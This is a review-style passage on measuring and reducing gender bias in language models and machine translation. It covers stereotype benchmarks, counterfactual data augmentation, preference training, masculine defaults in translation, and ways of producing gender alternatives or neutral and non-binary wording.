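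Of the methods tested on this model, only mixing examples of the gender task into the training data preserved its ability to control gender. The benefit didn't carry over to new wordings of the same instruction. Nor did it extend reliably between gender and formality, since examples of one did not consistently preserve control over the other.

Manna and colleagues found that TowerInstruct was better at following pronouns such as "she" after instruction tuning. This is a different skill from obeying a user who asks for the feminine form, and a model could improve at the first while becoming worse at the second.

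## Fine-tuning general-purpose language models on balanced data

If an English sentence refers to a doctor as "she" and the Spanish translation makes her a man, the translation is wrong. A language model writing a story about a doctor has no source text to follow, so either "he" or "she" is acceptable. Researchers who want to balance such a model must first decide what should be equal.

Some researchers define balance by word probabilities, so that after "The doctor said that" the model should assign about equal probability to "he" and "she". Others look at whether the model describes men and women differently, for example by calling men determined and women soft. Balance can also concern decisions, such as whether the model recognises male and female surgeons equally often. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it may balance its pronouns by making half the doctors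 in its stories women, but describe only the men as competent.

### Scoring stereotypes by probability

The two most common tests compare probabilities. For *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), US crowd workers wrote sentences with a gap and three ways to fill it. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (nonsense). Other examples offer a choice of three follow-up sentences. About 2,000 of the 16,995 examples concern gender, and the rest cover professions, race and religion.

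The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype, and 50 is ideal. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful option to the nonsense, and 100 is ideal. The researchers combine them as follows:

Combined score = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with a language modelling score (LMS) of 90 and a stereotype score (SS) of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. The calculation includes the LMS because a model that chose at random would have a perfect SS of 50 but be useless.

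Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, changed the group instead of the description. One of their pairs is about a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other version has "male". There are 1,508 pairs, of which 262 concern gender. "Male" and "female" may differ in frequency for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, so the test doesn't score those words. It hides each of the shared words in turn and adds up how well the model predicts them:

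Score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all the other words in S)

Here the uᵢ are the shared words. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher. On the gender pairs, this was 58.0% for BERT and 64.9% for the larger ALBERT.

Both tests count preferences without measuring their strength, so a preference of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 99 to 1. A score of 50 can also hide strong stereotypes in half the examples and equally strong reversals in the other half.

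The sentences are a bigger problem. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined about 100 examples from each part of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Only 6% of StereoSet's single-sentence examples, 3% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and none of StereoSet's two-sentence examples were free of faults. Ignoring typing errors and similar slips raised these shares only to between 7% and 10%.

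Some of the faults make the score meaningless. One pair contrasts "women" with "house burglars" as people likely to have murdered someone, which isn't a comparison between genders. In another, Vince is either "poor" or "rich", "so he had very little money". Any model that understands English should prefer "poor", but the test counts this preference as a stereotype. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) also notes that the sentences in CrowS-Pairs are short and centred on the United States.

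### Recognising surgeons

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested a task closer to real use. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. For each occupation they measured

Gap = share of women recognised − share of men recognised

One simple classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would start with a pool even more male than the profession. The same happened in most occupations, with the minority gender usually at a disadvantage.

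Deleting names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies reduced the gaps and hardly affected accuracy, but large gaps remained in some occupations. Other programs could still guess the person's gender from the remaining text 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This may be because men and women describe themselves differently or specialise in different parts of a profession. Removing one gender direction from word embeddings similarly left other traces of gender behind.

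### An early comparison

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared five methods on the language models of the time. Only one of them balanced the data, by training the model further on Wikipedia sentences and copies with the gendered words swapped (counterfactual data augmentation). The others were:

- further training with more dropout;
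- iterative nullspace projection;
- SentenceDebias, which extends hard debiasing from words to whole sentences;
- Self-Debias, which prompts the model to write discriminatory text and then makes the words it would have used less likely.

These results are for gender. The stereotype and language modelling scores come from StereoSet. Perplexity is measured on ordinary text, and lower is better, but the figures for BERT and GPT-2 aren't comparable with each other.

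| Method | BERT stereotype score | BERT perplexity | BERT language score | GPT-2 stereotype score | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 4.5 | 84.2 | 62.7 | 30.2 | 91.0 |
| Swapped copies | 59.6 | 4.1 | 83.1 | 64.0 | 35.3 | 90.4 |
| More dropout | 60.7 | 4.2 | 83.0 | 63.4 | 37.4 | 90.4 |
| Nullspace projection | 57.3 | 6.2 | 80.6 | 60.2 | 42.5 | 91.6 |
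| Self-Debias | 59.3 | 5.5 | 84.1 | 60.8 | 31.9 | 89.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.4 | 4.5 | 84.2 | 56.1 | 65.5 | 87.4 |

Seven of the ten debiased versions had a better stereotype score than the original model. Six of the seven had worse perplexity, though the difference was tiny for BERT with SentenceDebias. Five of the seven had a lower language modelling score. The largest improvement in stereotype score came from SentenceDebias on GPT-2, which also more than doubled the model's perplexity. Some of that improvement may come from the model getting worse at predicting text in general.

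Meade and colleagues found that adding copies of the training text with gendered words swapped did little to reduce bias in BERT and worsened GPT-2's stereotype score on one benchmark. On another, CrowS-Pairs, it lowered BERT's score from 57.25% to 56.11%, a difference of three of the 262 gender pairs, and left GPT-2's unchanged. They judged Self-Debias the strongest method overall. After fine-tuning on general language tasks, the debiased models did about as well as the originals, perhaps because they relearned whatever they had lost. If so, fine-tuning could also cause a model to relearn a stereotype.

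### Swapping the words in one sentence

To see why balanced data should help, consider what further training rewards. The model lowers its loss by giving a high probability to the words that actually occur:

L = −Σ log P(wᵢ | context)

GPT-2 and Llama predict each word from the words before it, while BERT predicts hidden words from both sides. Suppose the data contains "The doctor said he was late" and a copy with "she". If the model gives "he" a probability of p and "she" 1 − p, the average loss for that word is

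−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This loss is 1.20 at p = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. The formula contains no measure of fairness, so the balance must come entirely from the training sentences, and the model will learn any mistakes in badly made copies.

A simple program that replaces "her" with "his" would change the invented sentence "The senator thanked her doctor for helping her through her pregnancy" to "The senator thanked his doctor for helping his through his pregnancy." The first replacement is useful because the data now has a male senator to match the female one. The second is ungrammatical because "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him", and here it should be "him". A program that analyses grammar could avoid this mistake, but it would still write "his pregnancy", which is grammatical but almost never true.

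Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, try to repair such copies with a larger language model. Their method has four steps:

1. Swap the gendered words in sentences from news commentary.
2. Have Llama 3 8B rephrase each result with more context, so that it reads like natural text.
3. Estimate how uncertain the smaller target model is about the meaning of each new sentence, by sampling several rewordings and grouping those that mean the same. Discard the 30% with the highest uncertainty.
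4. Fine-tune the target model on the rest.

In the example, Llama might write "The senator thanked his doctor for looking after his wife during her pregnancy." This is correct and plausible, but the pregnant senator has become a man with a pregnant wife. The method aims to make the new text resemble the model's original training data, which is also where the stereotypes came from. The filter doesn't check facts, so it can keep a false sentence whose meaning is clear, and it may discard a true one that a biased model has trouble interpreting. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove valuable examples.

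The extra context did help the models keep their language ability:

| Model and training | Stereotype score | Language score | Combined score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT, plain swapping | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, swapping with context | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
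| GPT-2, plain swapping | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, swapping with context | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Plain swapping lowered BERT's language modelling score by 11.5 points and GPT-2's by 7.9. With context, the scores fell by 1.2 and 2.2. Context did much less to reduce bias further. BERT's CrowS-Pairs scores correspond to 152 of the 262 gender pairs before fine-tuning, 144 after plain swapping and 140 after swapping with context. GPT-2 was already close to 50 on that test before fine-tuning.

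A useful control would have been to have Llama expand the original sentences without swapping any gender, to show how much of the benefit comes simply from training on richer text. The comparison with other methods is also unreliable. The figures for Self-Debias and SentenceDebias on GPT-2 match those of Meade and colleagues with the two methods switched, even though the original GPT-2 scored 91.0 on language modelling in that study and 77.5 in this one.

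The researchers also tested DistilBERT, T5 and Llama 3.2 1B, but only on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Llama's stereotype score fell over the first 25 passes through the data and then levelled off. The method brought the StereoSet score of T5, an encoder-decoder model, close to balance and clearly improved its CrowS-Pairs score.

### Balancing the data before training

Fine-tuning is meant to correct associations that a model has already formed. A developer could instead balance the model's original training text, but testing this takes a lot of computing time because every experiment requires training a new model. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, reduced that time by using small BERT-like models trained on only about 100 million words, including children's books and speech addressed to children. One training run takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor,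 compared with over 500 for BERT.

Words for men made up 2.07% of the original text and words for women 1.03%. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the genders swapped, which enlarged the text by about 59%. They then trained the model on the combined text with the usual task of predicting hidden words. As a control, they trained another model on the original text plus as many randomly chosen duplicate sentences as there were swapped copies.

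The swapped copies slowed learning at first, but with longer training the model nearly caught up with the ordinary model and showed clearly less bias. The random duplicates had a similar effect on performance but reduced bias only slightly, which is good evidence that the balance helped reduce bias, not just the extra text. Repeating the experiment with four random starting points gave similar results.

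The study doesn't establish that balancing early is better than balancing later. The researchers also reduced bias by fine-tuning finished models on swapped copies, but those copies came from a different set of Wikipedia sentences. They measured bias as the average of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which has all the faults of those tests, and didn't test what the models do in a task. They consider such small models a way to find promising methods, which others should then confirm on larger ones.

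Trhlik and colleagues also found that deleting toxic sentences from the training text reduced bias markedly, but having a large language model rewrite them politely reduced it surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the larger model's own biases. The context-aware method carries the same risk because it uses Llama to rewrite swapped sentences.

### Preferred and rejected answers

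Using "he" and "she" equally often is not enough to make a chatbot's answers fair, so Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *GenderAlign*, trained models on about 8,000 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They started from sexist sentences in existing datasets and passages about gender from books. GPT-3.5 turned each into a question and wrote an unbiased answer as the preferred one. A weaker version of Llama 2, not trained on human preferences, wrote the rejected one. In one example, the question suggests that it is normal for women to cook at home, and the rejected answer agrees, calling it a traditional role.

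The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x))])

P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ the probability under the original. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in P. At the start, P equals P₀ and the loss is 0.693. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which also uses DPO against gender bias, sets β to 0.1. With that value, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. The older alternative is reinforcement learning with a separate model that estimates how good each answer is. This can be unstable, and *BiasGRPO* (2026) notes that such estimates are especially unreliable for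 bias.

The model can lower the loss by learning any difference between the preferred and rejected answers. Three people checked the answers in GenderAlign and found that 99.7% of the preferred ones were free of gender bias, but only 50.4% of the rejected ones were biased. In about half the pairs, therefore, both answers were unbiased, and the model learned to prefer the one that was better in other ways. It could also lower the loss by imitating GPT-3.5's style. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes preference pairs with a more direct contrast, between factual and counterfactual examples, for teaching a model to rewrite biased sentences.

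Zhang and colleagues compared their data with the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences about five times as large. Human judges ranked the answers of three models from least biased (3 points) to most biased (1 point). BBQ asks questions about people, and its bias score should be near zero. The last column shows how closely the model's pronouns follow the share of women in each job, where zero means no relationship:

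| Model and training data | Human ranking | BBQ accuracy (%) | BBQ bias, answer open | BBQ bias, answer settled | Pronouns and jobs (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 1.58 | 27.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.434 |
| Llama 2 7B, HH-RLHF | 1.91 | 33.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.361 |
| Llama 2 7B, GenderAlign | 2.51 | 30.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.372 |
| Llama 2 13B, none | 1.64 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 0.592 |
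| Llama 2 13B, HH-RLHF | 2.01 | 40.4 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 0.686 |
| Llama 2 13B, GenderAlign | 2.35 | 39.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.546 |

GenderAlign was clearly best in the human ranking, but the questions came from the same dataset as the training examples. The BBQ results are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that guesses has a bias score near zero. BBQ offers three answers to each question, so random guessing would give 33% accuracy, and all three of the smaller models were at or below that. In the pronoun test, GenderAlign reduced the correlation for both sizes, but only from 0.592 to 0.546 in the larger model.

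### Whether the gains reach real tasks

The advantage of added context disappeared when Parihar and colleagues moved from probability tests to the biographies. For both BERT and GPT-2, the gap between men and women was about the same as after plain swapping. Context helped BERT keep its ability to predict text, but it didn't make the model's decisions about people any fairer. This fits the weak link Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found between scores for word embeddings and bias in tasks.

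The way a test puts its question can also change the result. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, gave 19 openly available language models the same material in two forms. In the isolated form, a model considers one person or group at a time, as in "Should the school hire Mary?" In the comparative form, it has to choose between Mary and James. The main measure is the parity gap:

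Parity gap = average of [P(first option) − P(second option)]

A gap of 0 means no preference, and a gap of 1 means that the model always chooses the first option, which is the stereotype in most gender tests. On sentences from Reddit, Qwen2.5 32B had a gap of about 0.02 in the isolated form, where it judged each statement separately. In the comparative form, the gap for the same statements was 0.74, which means that the model chose the stereotype in 87% of comparisons. The difference between the two forms largely disappeared when the text contained enough information to determine the answer.

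A slight bias can produce a large gap when a model has to choose between candidates. If a model rates James slightly more suitable than Mary, it may recommend both when asked about them separately but choose James every time it has to pick one. Mary is then never chosen, and a test that asks about each candidate separately would miss this. Similarly, a translation system can turn a 70% preference for the masculine into a masculine form in every sentence.

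Asking the models to reason step by step made their comparisons more biased. Without this instruction, the gaps on the Reddit sentences fell from between 0.51 and 0.82 to at most 0.22. On three of the five main tests, larger models had significantly larger gender gaps in comparisons, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.82. Most models favoured women when choosing who should receive an advantage, so the bias wasn't always against women.

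Marcuzzi and colleagues also let the models decline to choose, and describe the effect on the remaining choices as marginal. This doesn't match their BBQ figures, where the gap shrank by more than five percentage points in nine of the ten main models. The models declined in at least 80% of the BBQ comparisons. They declined in at most 44% of comparisons on the Reddit sentences, and the gaps in their remaining choices there stayed between 50 and 83 percentage points.

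The study didn't include any debiased models, so it can't show whether balanced training still reduces bias when a model compares two people directly. It does show that the usual tests could miss bias in such comparisons, because CrowS-Pairs scores each sentence separately and a classifier for Bias in Bios reads one biography at a time. A developer who wants to use a model to choose between job applicants would have to test it on pairs of applicants.

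There is even less evidence on the largest current models. Llama 2 13B was the largest model in these training experiments, and Marcuzzi and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) covers commercial models and compares two inclusivity indices for each. The indices differed significantly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (p = 0.018) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.003), in opposite directions, but not for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5. Even when the indices don't differ significantly, outsiders can't tell whether balanced data is the reason. Companies don't publish the preference data used to train such models, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues made their own.

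## What counts as fair when the text does not state a gender

"The professor helped the kid" doesn't state either person's gender, but a Spanish translation usually has to. In the 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues list "profesor" and "profesora" for the professor and "niño" and "niña" for the kid, which makes four possible translations. Adding the neutral forms "profesore" and "niñe" brings the total to nine.

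When the source text doesn't state a gender, masculine and feminine translations can both be correct, so one translation can't show whether a system is biased. In August 2024, Savoldi and colleagues had DeepL, Google Translate, ChatGPT and Gemini translate "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner" into Italian, German and French. The girl's partner was masculine in all 12 translations. That result alone could come from an assumption that the girl is straight or from a masculine default. The boy's partner was also masculine in 10 of 12, so the masculine default is probably the main reason.

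*ConGA* also holds that giving a gender to someone whose gender the text doesn't state isn't an error in itself, but that consistently favouring one gender is a sign of bias. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) uses a stricter definition, in which choosing any gender in such cases is biased. By that definition, a system that always writes "el profesor" is no more biased than one that writes "la profesora" half the time.

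None of the four methods can determine the professor's gender from a sentence that doesn't state it. Gender tags require someone to supply the gender, and added context helps only if nearby text reveals it. Debiased embeddings and balanced fine-tuning can only change which gender the system produces when it has no such information.

### Five possible standards

A system could follow employment statistics, either to make the best guess about each person or to make its translations as a whole resemble the real workforce. These aims conflict. Suppose 70% of professors are men. A system that always uses the masculine "el profesor" is right in 70% of cases, but its translations contain no female professors. A system that uses the masculine at random 70% of the time matches the statistics, but it is right about the person in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Someone also has to decide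 which country and year the statistics should come from, and employment statistics don't help with the kid, who has no occupation.

Choosing each gender equally often would avoid reproducing the inequalities of the job market. But each choice would be random, so the system would describe half of all midwives as men, and a person's gender could change from one sentence to the next unless the system kept track of its first choice. Equal totals across all jobs can also hide stereotypes about particular ones.

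A system that offers both the masculine and the feminine translation doesn't have to guess the gender. This works for someone translating a short message who knows the people in it, but not for subtitles or an automatically translated web page, where the reader needs a single text.

Neutral wording also avoids guessing a gender, and it includes people who are neither men nor women. The Spanish could be "Alguien del profesorado ayudó a la criatura", roughly "Someone from the teaching staff helped the little one". This is correct but much stiffer than the English.

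In a 2017 survey, French speakers tended to think of men when the questions used the masculine for people in general. Other studies found that pointing out its general meaning made no difference. *GeNRe* (2025), which describes a program for rewriting French in neutral terms, cites these findings against the possible objection that no rewording is necessary because the masculine already covers everyone.

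Finally, the system could ask the user, who may know the person's gender. But someone reading a foreign news article usually doesn't, and few people would want to answer a question about every person in a long document.

A system can combine these standards. It could ask the user about the gender when they are likely to know it, and otherwise use neutral wording where it sounds natural. Statistics and equal shares matter most when the system can do neither and has to guess.

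### How systems choose by default

Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, compared translations with both equal shares and employment statistics. Their measure is called GRAPE, short for "gender ratio probabilities":

GRAPE = (p − r) / r

Here p is the share of translations that use a given gender, and r is the share that the standard requires. If the standard is equal shares, r is 0.5. A system that uses the masculine 90% of the time then scores (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8 for the masculine, which means it uses 80% more masculine forms than the standard requires. Its score for the feminine is −0.8.

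The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 9,805 short English texts that mention people in 436 groups of occupations without giving their gender. Experts checked the texts, and six systems translated them into French and Greek. A language model then identified the gender of each translated occupation, which it had done with over 98% accuracy in a separate test. These are the GRAPE scores for the masculine:

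| System | French, equal shares | Greek, equal shares | French, statistics | Greek, statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 600 million parameters | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| M2M-100 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| EuroLLM, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Google Translate | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

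Google Translate's score of 0.97 in Greek means that 98.5% of its gendered translations were masculine. The Greek scores are lower when measured against workforce statistics because the Greek workforce has a larger share of men. The figures imply that the reference workforce is about 57% men in Greece and 51% in France. The measure excludes translations that left the gender open, which were fewer than 15% on average.

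The systems gave most occupations the same gender almost every time. On average, they used one gender for more than 80% of the texts in 374 of the 436 groups, and for every text in 293. A single text with a masculine plumber is not evidence of bias, but using the same gender for all of the roughly 22 texts in a group is. A system that chose at random would do that about once in two million attempts.

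The few mostly feminine groups included nurses, midwives and cleaning supervisors. The masculine ones included miners and judges, but also visual artists and high-school teachers, whom people don't particularly associate with men. Using stereotype ratings from 1975, the researchers found that every system used the masculine at least 83% of the time for neutral occupations. For stereotypically feminine occupations, the share ranged from 38% to 73%, depending on the system and language.

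When translating into French, most systems used the masculine for secretaries more than 80% of the time, although over 90% of secretaries in France are women. If exactly 80% of the translations were masculine and 90% of secretaries were women, GRAPE would be 7 for the masculine and −0.78 for the feminine. Both numbers describe the same translations, so scores that compare translations with workforce statistics are easy to misread.

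Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues argue that the systems' translations reflect the labour market of decades ago and are falling further behind as society changes. The translations correlated slightly more with the stereotype ratings than with current employment. But the study didn't compare translations from different years, so it can't show that the gap is growing.

Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, found a similar masculine default in sentences such as "The clever assistant finished the work". They used 30 occupations, split evenly among mostly female, mostly male and mixed ones. People labelled the gender in translations by DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and EuroLLM 9B. On average, 73.5% of the Spanish translations were masculine, as were 72.3% of the Greek and 67.3% of the German. GPT-4o had the highest masculine share, averaging 77% across the three languages.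 EuroLLM had the lowest, at 66%, but partly because it made more mistakes of other kinds.

In Dutch, between 60% and 75% of the translations were neutral. This is due more to the language than to the systems, because most Dutch words for occupations have the same form for all genders.

Adjectives made little difference to mostly male or mixed occupations, which systems still translated as masculine about 90% of the time. For mostly female occupations, "pleasant" and "shy" made feminine translations more likely. "Stable" also reduced the masculine share, but probably because systems often translated it as the word for a horse stable, which counted as an error.

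### Offering every version

In December 2018, Google began showing both feminine and masculine translations for single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, and for phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. "O bir doktor", for example, gave both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

The original system generated the masculine and feminine translations separately. They often differed in other ways too, so it failed to show both versions for up to 40% of eligible queries. Johnson describes the method that replaced it in 2020 for translation into English:

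1. The system translates the text as usual.
2. A program checks whether a gender-neutral phrase has become gendered.
3. If it has, a second model rewrites the translation in the other gender.
4. The user sees both versions if gender is the only difference between them.

By Johnson's strict definition of bias, this removed at least 90% of the bias in translations from Hungarian, Finnish and Persian. For Turkish, it removed 95%, compared with 60% under the old method. When the system showed two versions, doing so was correct 97% of the time.

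Coverage is still limited. The feature had included Finnish since 2020, but when Savoldi and colleagues tried a pair of Finnish sentences in 2025, Google Translate produced only a male doctor and a female nurse. According to Google's help page, Translate offers both translations for short phrases and sentences in fewer languages than for single words, and the only options are feminine and masculine. DeepL also offers alternatives for simple sentences.

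A list of complete translations soon becomes too long. With two genders and n people, there are 2ⁿ versions, so a sentence about four people has 16. The 2025 review cites a study in which realistic sentences had more than ten.

Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, avoid the list by putting the choices inside a single translation. For the professor and the kid, it would look like this:

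(El profesor / La profesora) ayudó (al niño / a la niña)

Ten people would need at least ten such choices, but not 1,024 separate translations. The model also links all the words that refer to the same person, so if a user changes "el secretario" to "la secretaria", "enojado" (angry) becomes "enojada".

To train the model, Garg and colleagues had a program add these choices to ordinary translations. They tested it on sentences about one to three people of unknown gender and on sentences that did state the gender, where it should offer no choice. The last two columns show the difference in BLEU between masculine and feminine translations, for an ordinary model and for the new one:

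| English into | Choices offered when needed (%) | Offered choices that were needed (%) | BLEU gap, ordinary | BLEU gap, with choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87.5 | 86.7 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| Spanish | 92.0 | 94.3 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| French | 86.7 | 87.3 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Portuguese | 94.4 | 92.2 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Russian | 77.2 | 80.7 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Italian | 89.4 | 93.7 | 11.6 | 3.2 |

General translation quality fell by at most 0.7 BLEU points. Only 38% to 62% of the masculine-feminine pairs matched those in the human translations, but much of the mismatch probably comes from differences in wording. When the program only had to add choices to an existing human translation, 79% to 88% matched. The researchers didn't test whether people would find an interface with these choices convenient.

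Users of a language model can ask for alternatives. Hackenbuchner and colleagues asked GPT-4o for "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender" for 30 sentences. It gave an average of 2.4 versions per sentence in Greek, 2.6 in Spanish, 2.7 in Dutch and 3.8 in German. Masculine and feminine versions were about equally common in Greek, Spanish and German, but the researchers had asked for every alternative, so this doesn't mean the model had become less biased. Neutral versions made up 17% of the German alternatives, 8% of the Spanish and 2% of the Greek. Most of EuroLLM's answers to the request were missing, cut off or in English.

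### Writing neutrally

Sometimes a translation is neutral without any effort. Italian, for example, usually omits subject pronouns, and many of its adjectives have one form for both genders. In the TED talks that *ConGA* covers, 488 of the English references to people had no gendered counterpart in TowerInstruct's Italian translations, and 535 had one.

Elsewhere the translator has to find another wording. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, tested whether language models can do this when appropriate. Their test set, mGeNTE, has 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament for each target language (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek). The translation should be neutral for the half of the English sentences that leave the gender open, and gendered for the half that state it.

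Professional translators wrote the neutral versions, and three of them worked on the same 200 sentences in each language. Their versions were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, so a score such as BLEU would penalise many good translations. Neutral wording can also change the meaning. For "Pensioners are in favour", the German version uses "people in retirement", but one Spanish version is "There are pensioners who are in favour", which is a weaker claim.

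The researchers tested five open models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model first had to label the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly. The labels were good, with average F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.94 for every model and language. The translations were much less reliable, because the models often wrote a gendered translation after labelling a sentence "neutral", in many cases more than half the time. Qwen 2.5 72B did best overall, and Greek and Italian had the fewest correct neutral translations.

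The prompt made a considerable difference. The models performed best when the prompt included guidelines on neutral language and told them to act as specialist translators, and worst when it did neither. Larger models benefited more from these instructions, and without them Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models.

Savoldi and colleagues then examined which parts of the prompt most influenced Qwen's output. The label depended mostly on the task description and on any words like "he" and "her" in the sentence. The translation depended more on the guidelines and the examples of neutral translations. The label influenced gendered translations about as much as neutral ones, so making a model label a sentence as ambiguous is not enough to make it translate the sentence neutrally.

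GPT-4o judged the translations and agreed with human labels in 92% of cases. It was much less reliable in the GENDEROUS study, where it labelled most of the neutral Dutch translations as male, so a model used as a judge may need to be checked again when the language changes.

In November 2026, Manna and colleagues still described gender-neutral and non-binary translation as a weakness of leading systems, but the studies they cite are from 2025.

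### "They" and newer pronouns

In "The assistant finished their work", the assistant may be non-binary or someone whose gender is unknown. The masculine "el asistente" is one of several acceptable translations if the gender is unknown, but it misgenders a non-binary person. Hackenbuchner and colleagues therefore counted any masculine or feminine translation as wrong in their 30 sentences containing "their". This is strict, since "their" doesn't prove that someone is non-binary, and they accepted the same forms for "The assistant finished the work".

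These are the shares of masculine translations in percent, with the neutral share added for Dutch:

| System | Greek | German | Spanish | Dutch | Dutch, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 76 | 53 | 77 | 70 | 7 |
| Google Translate | 50 | 53 | 83 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 83 | 87 | 23 | 70 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 87 | 57 | 73 | 63 | 17 |

In Greek, German and Spanish, at most 7% of any system's translations were neutral. In Dutch, most systems' translations were less neutral when the source text used "their", because the systems often translated it as "zijn" (his). DeepL and Google Translate also sometimes read "their" as plural and translated one firefighter as several.

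Some people use newer pronouns such as "xe" or "ey". In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) tested how Google Translate, Bing and DeepL translated them from English into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian. The systems often copied the pronoun unchanged. When they did translate "xe" or "ey", they produced a gendered pronoun in 56% of cases. One German translation turned "Olivia found eir ring" into a sentence about an "Eir-Ring", as if this were a type of ring. Even with "they", only half of the Italian translations were grammatical.

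Translation into English could also lose gender neutrality. The systems translated the gender-neutral Danish pronoun "hen" as "he" about 72% of the time and never as "they".

Lauscher and colleagues also surveyed fewer than 50 people, recruited largely through LGBTQ groups, about how a system should translate their own or their friends' pronouns. The most popular answer was to use a pronoun associated with the same identity in the target language, but many preferred to avoid pronouns or gender altogether. German speakers disagreed even about how to translate "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy". Some repeated Liam's name, some wrote "die Person", some used the new pronoun "dey", and others rephrased the sentence to avoid a pronoun.

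The sample is too small and too heavily young to show how common each preference is, but the answers differ enough that no single rule would suit everyone. Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users choose how the system translates pronouns, provided the users know which pronouns the person referred to uses. Otherwise, they suggest wording that doesn't assign a gender, because it is less likely to misgender someone.
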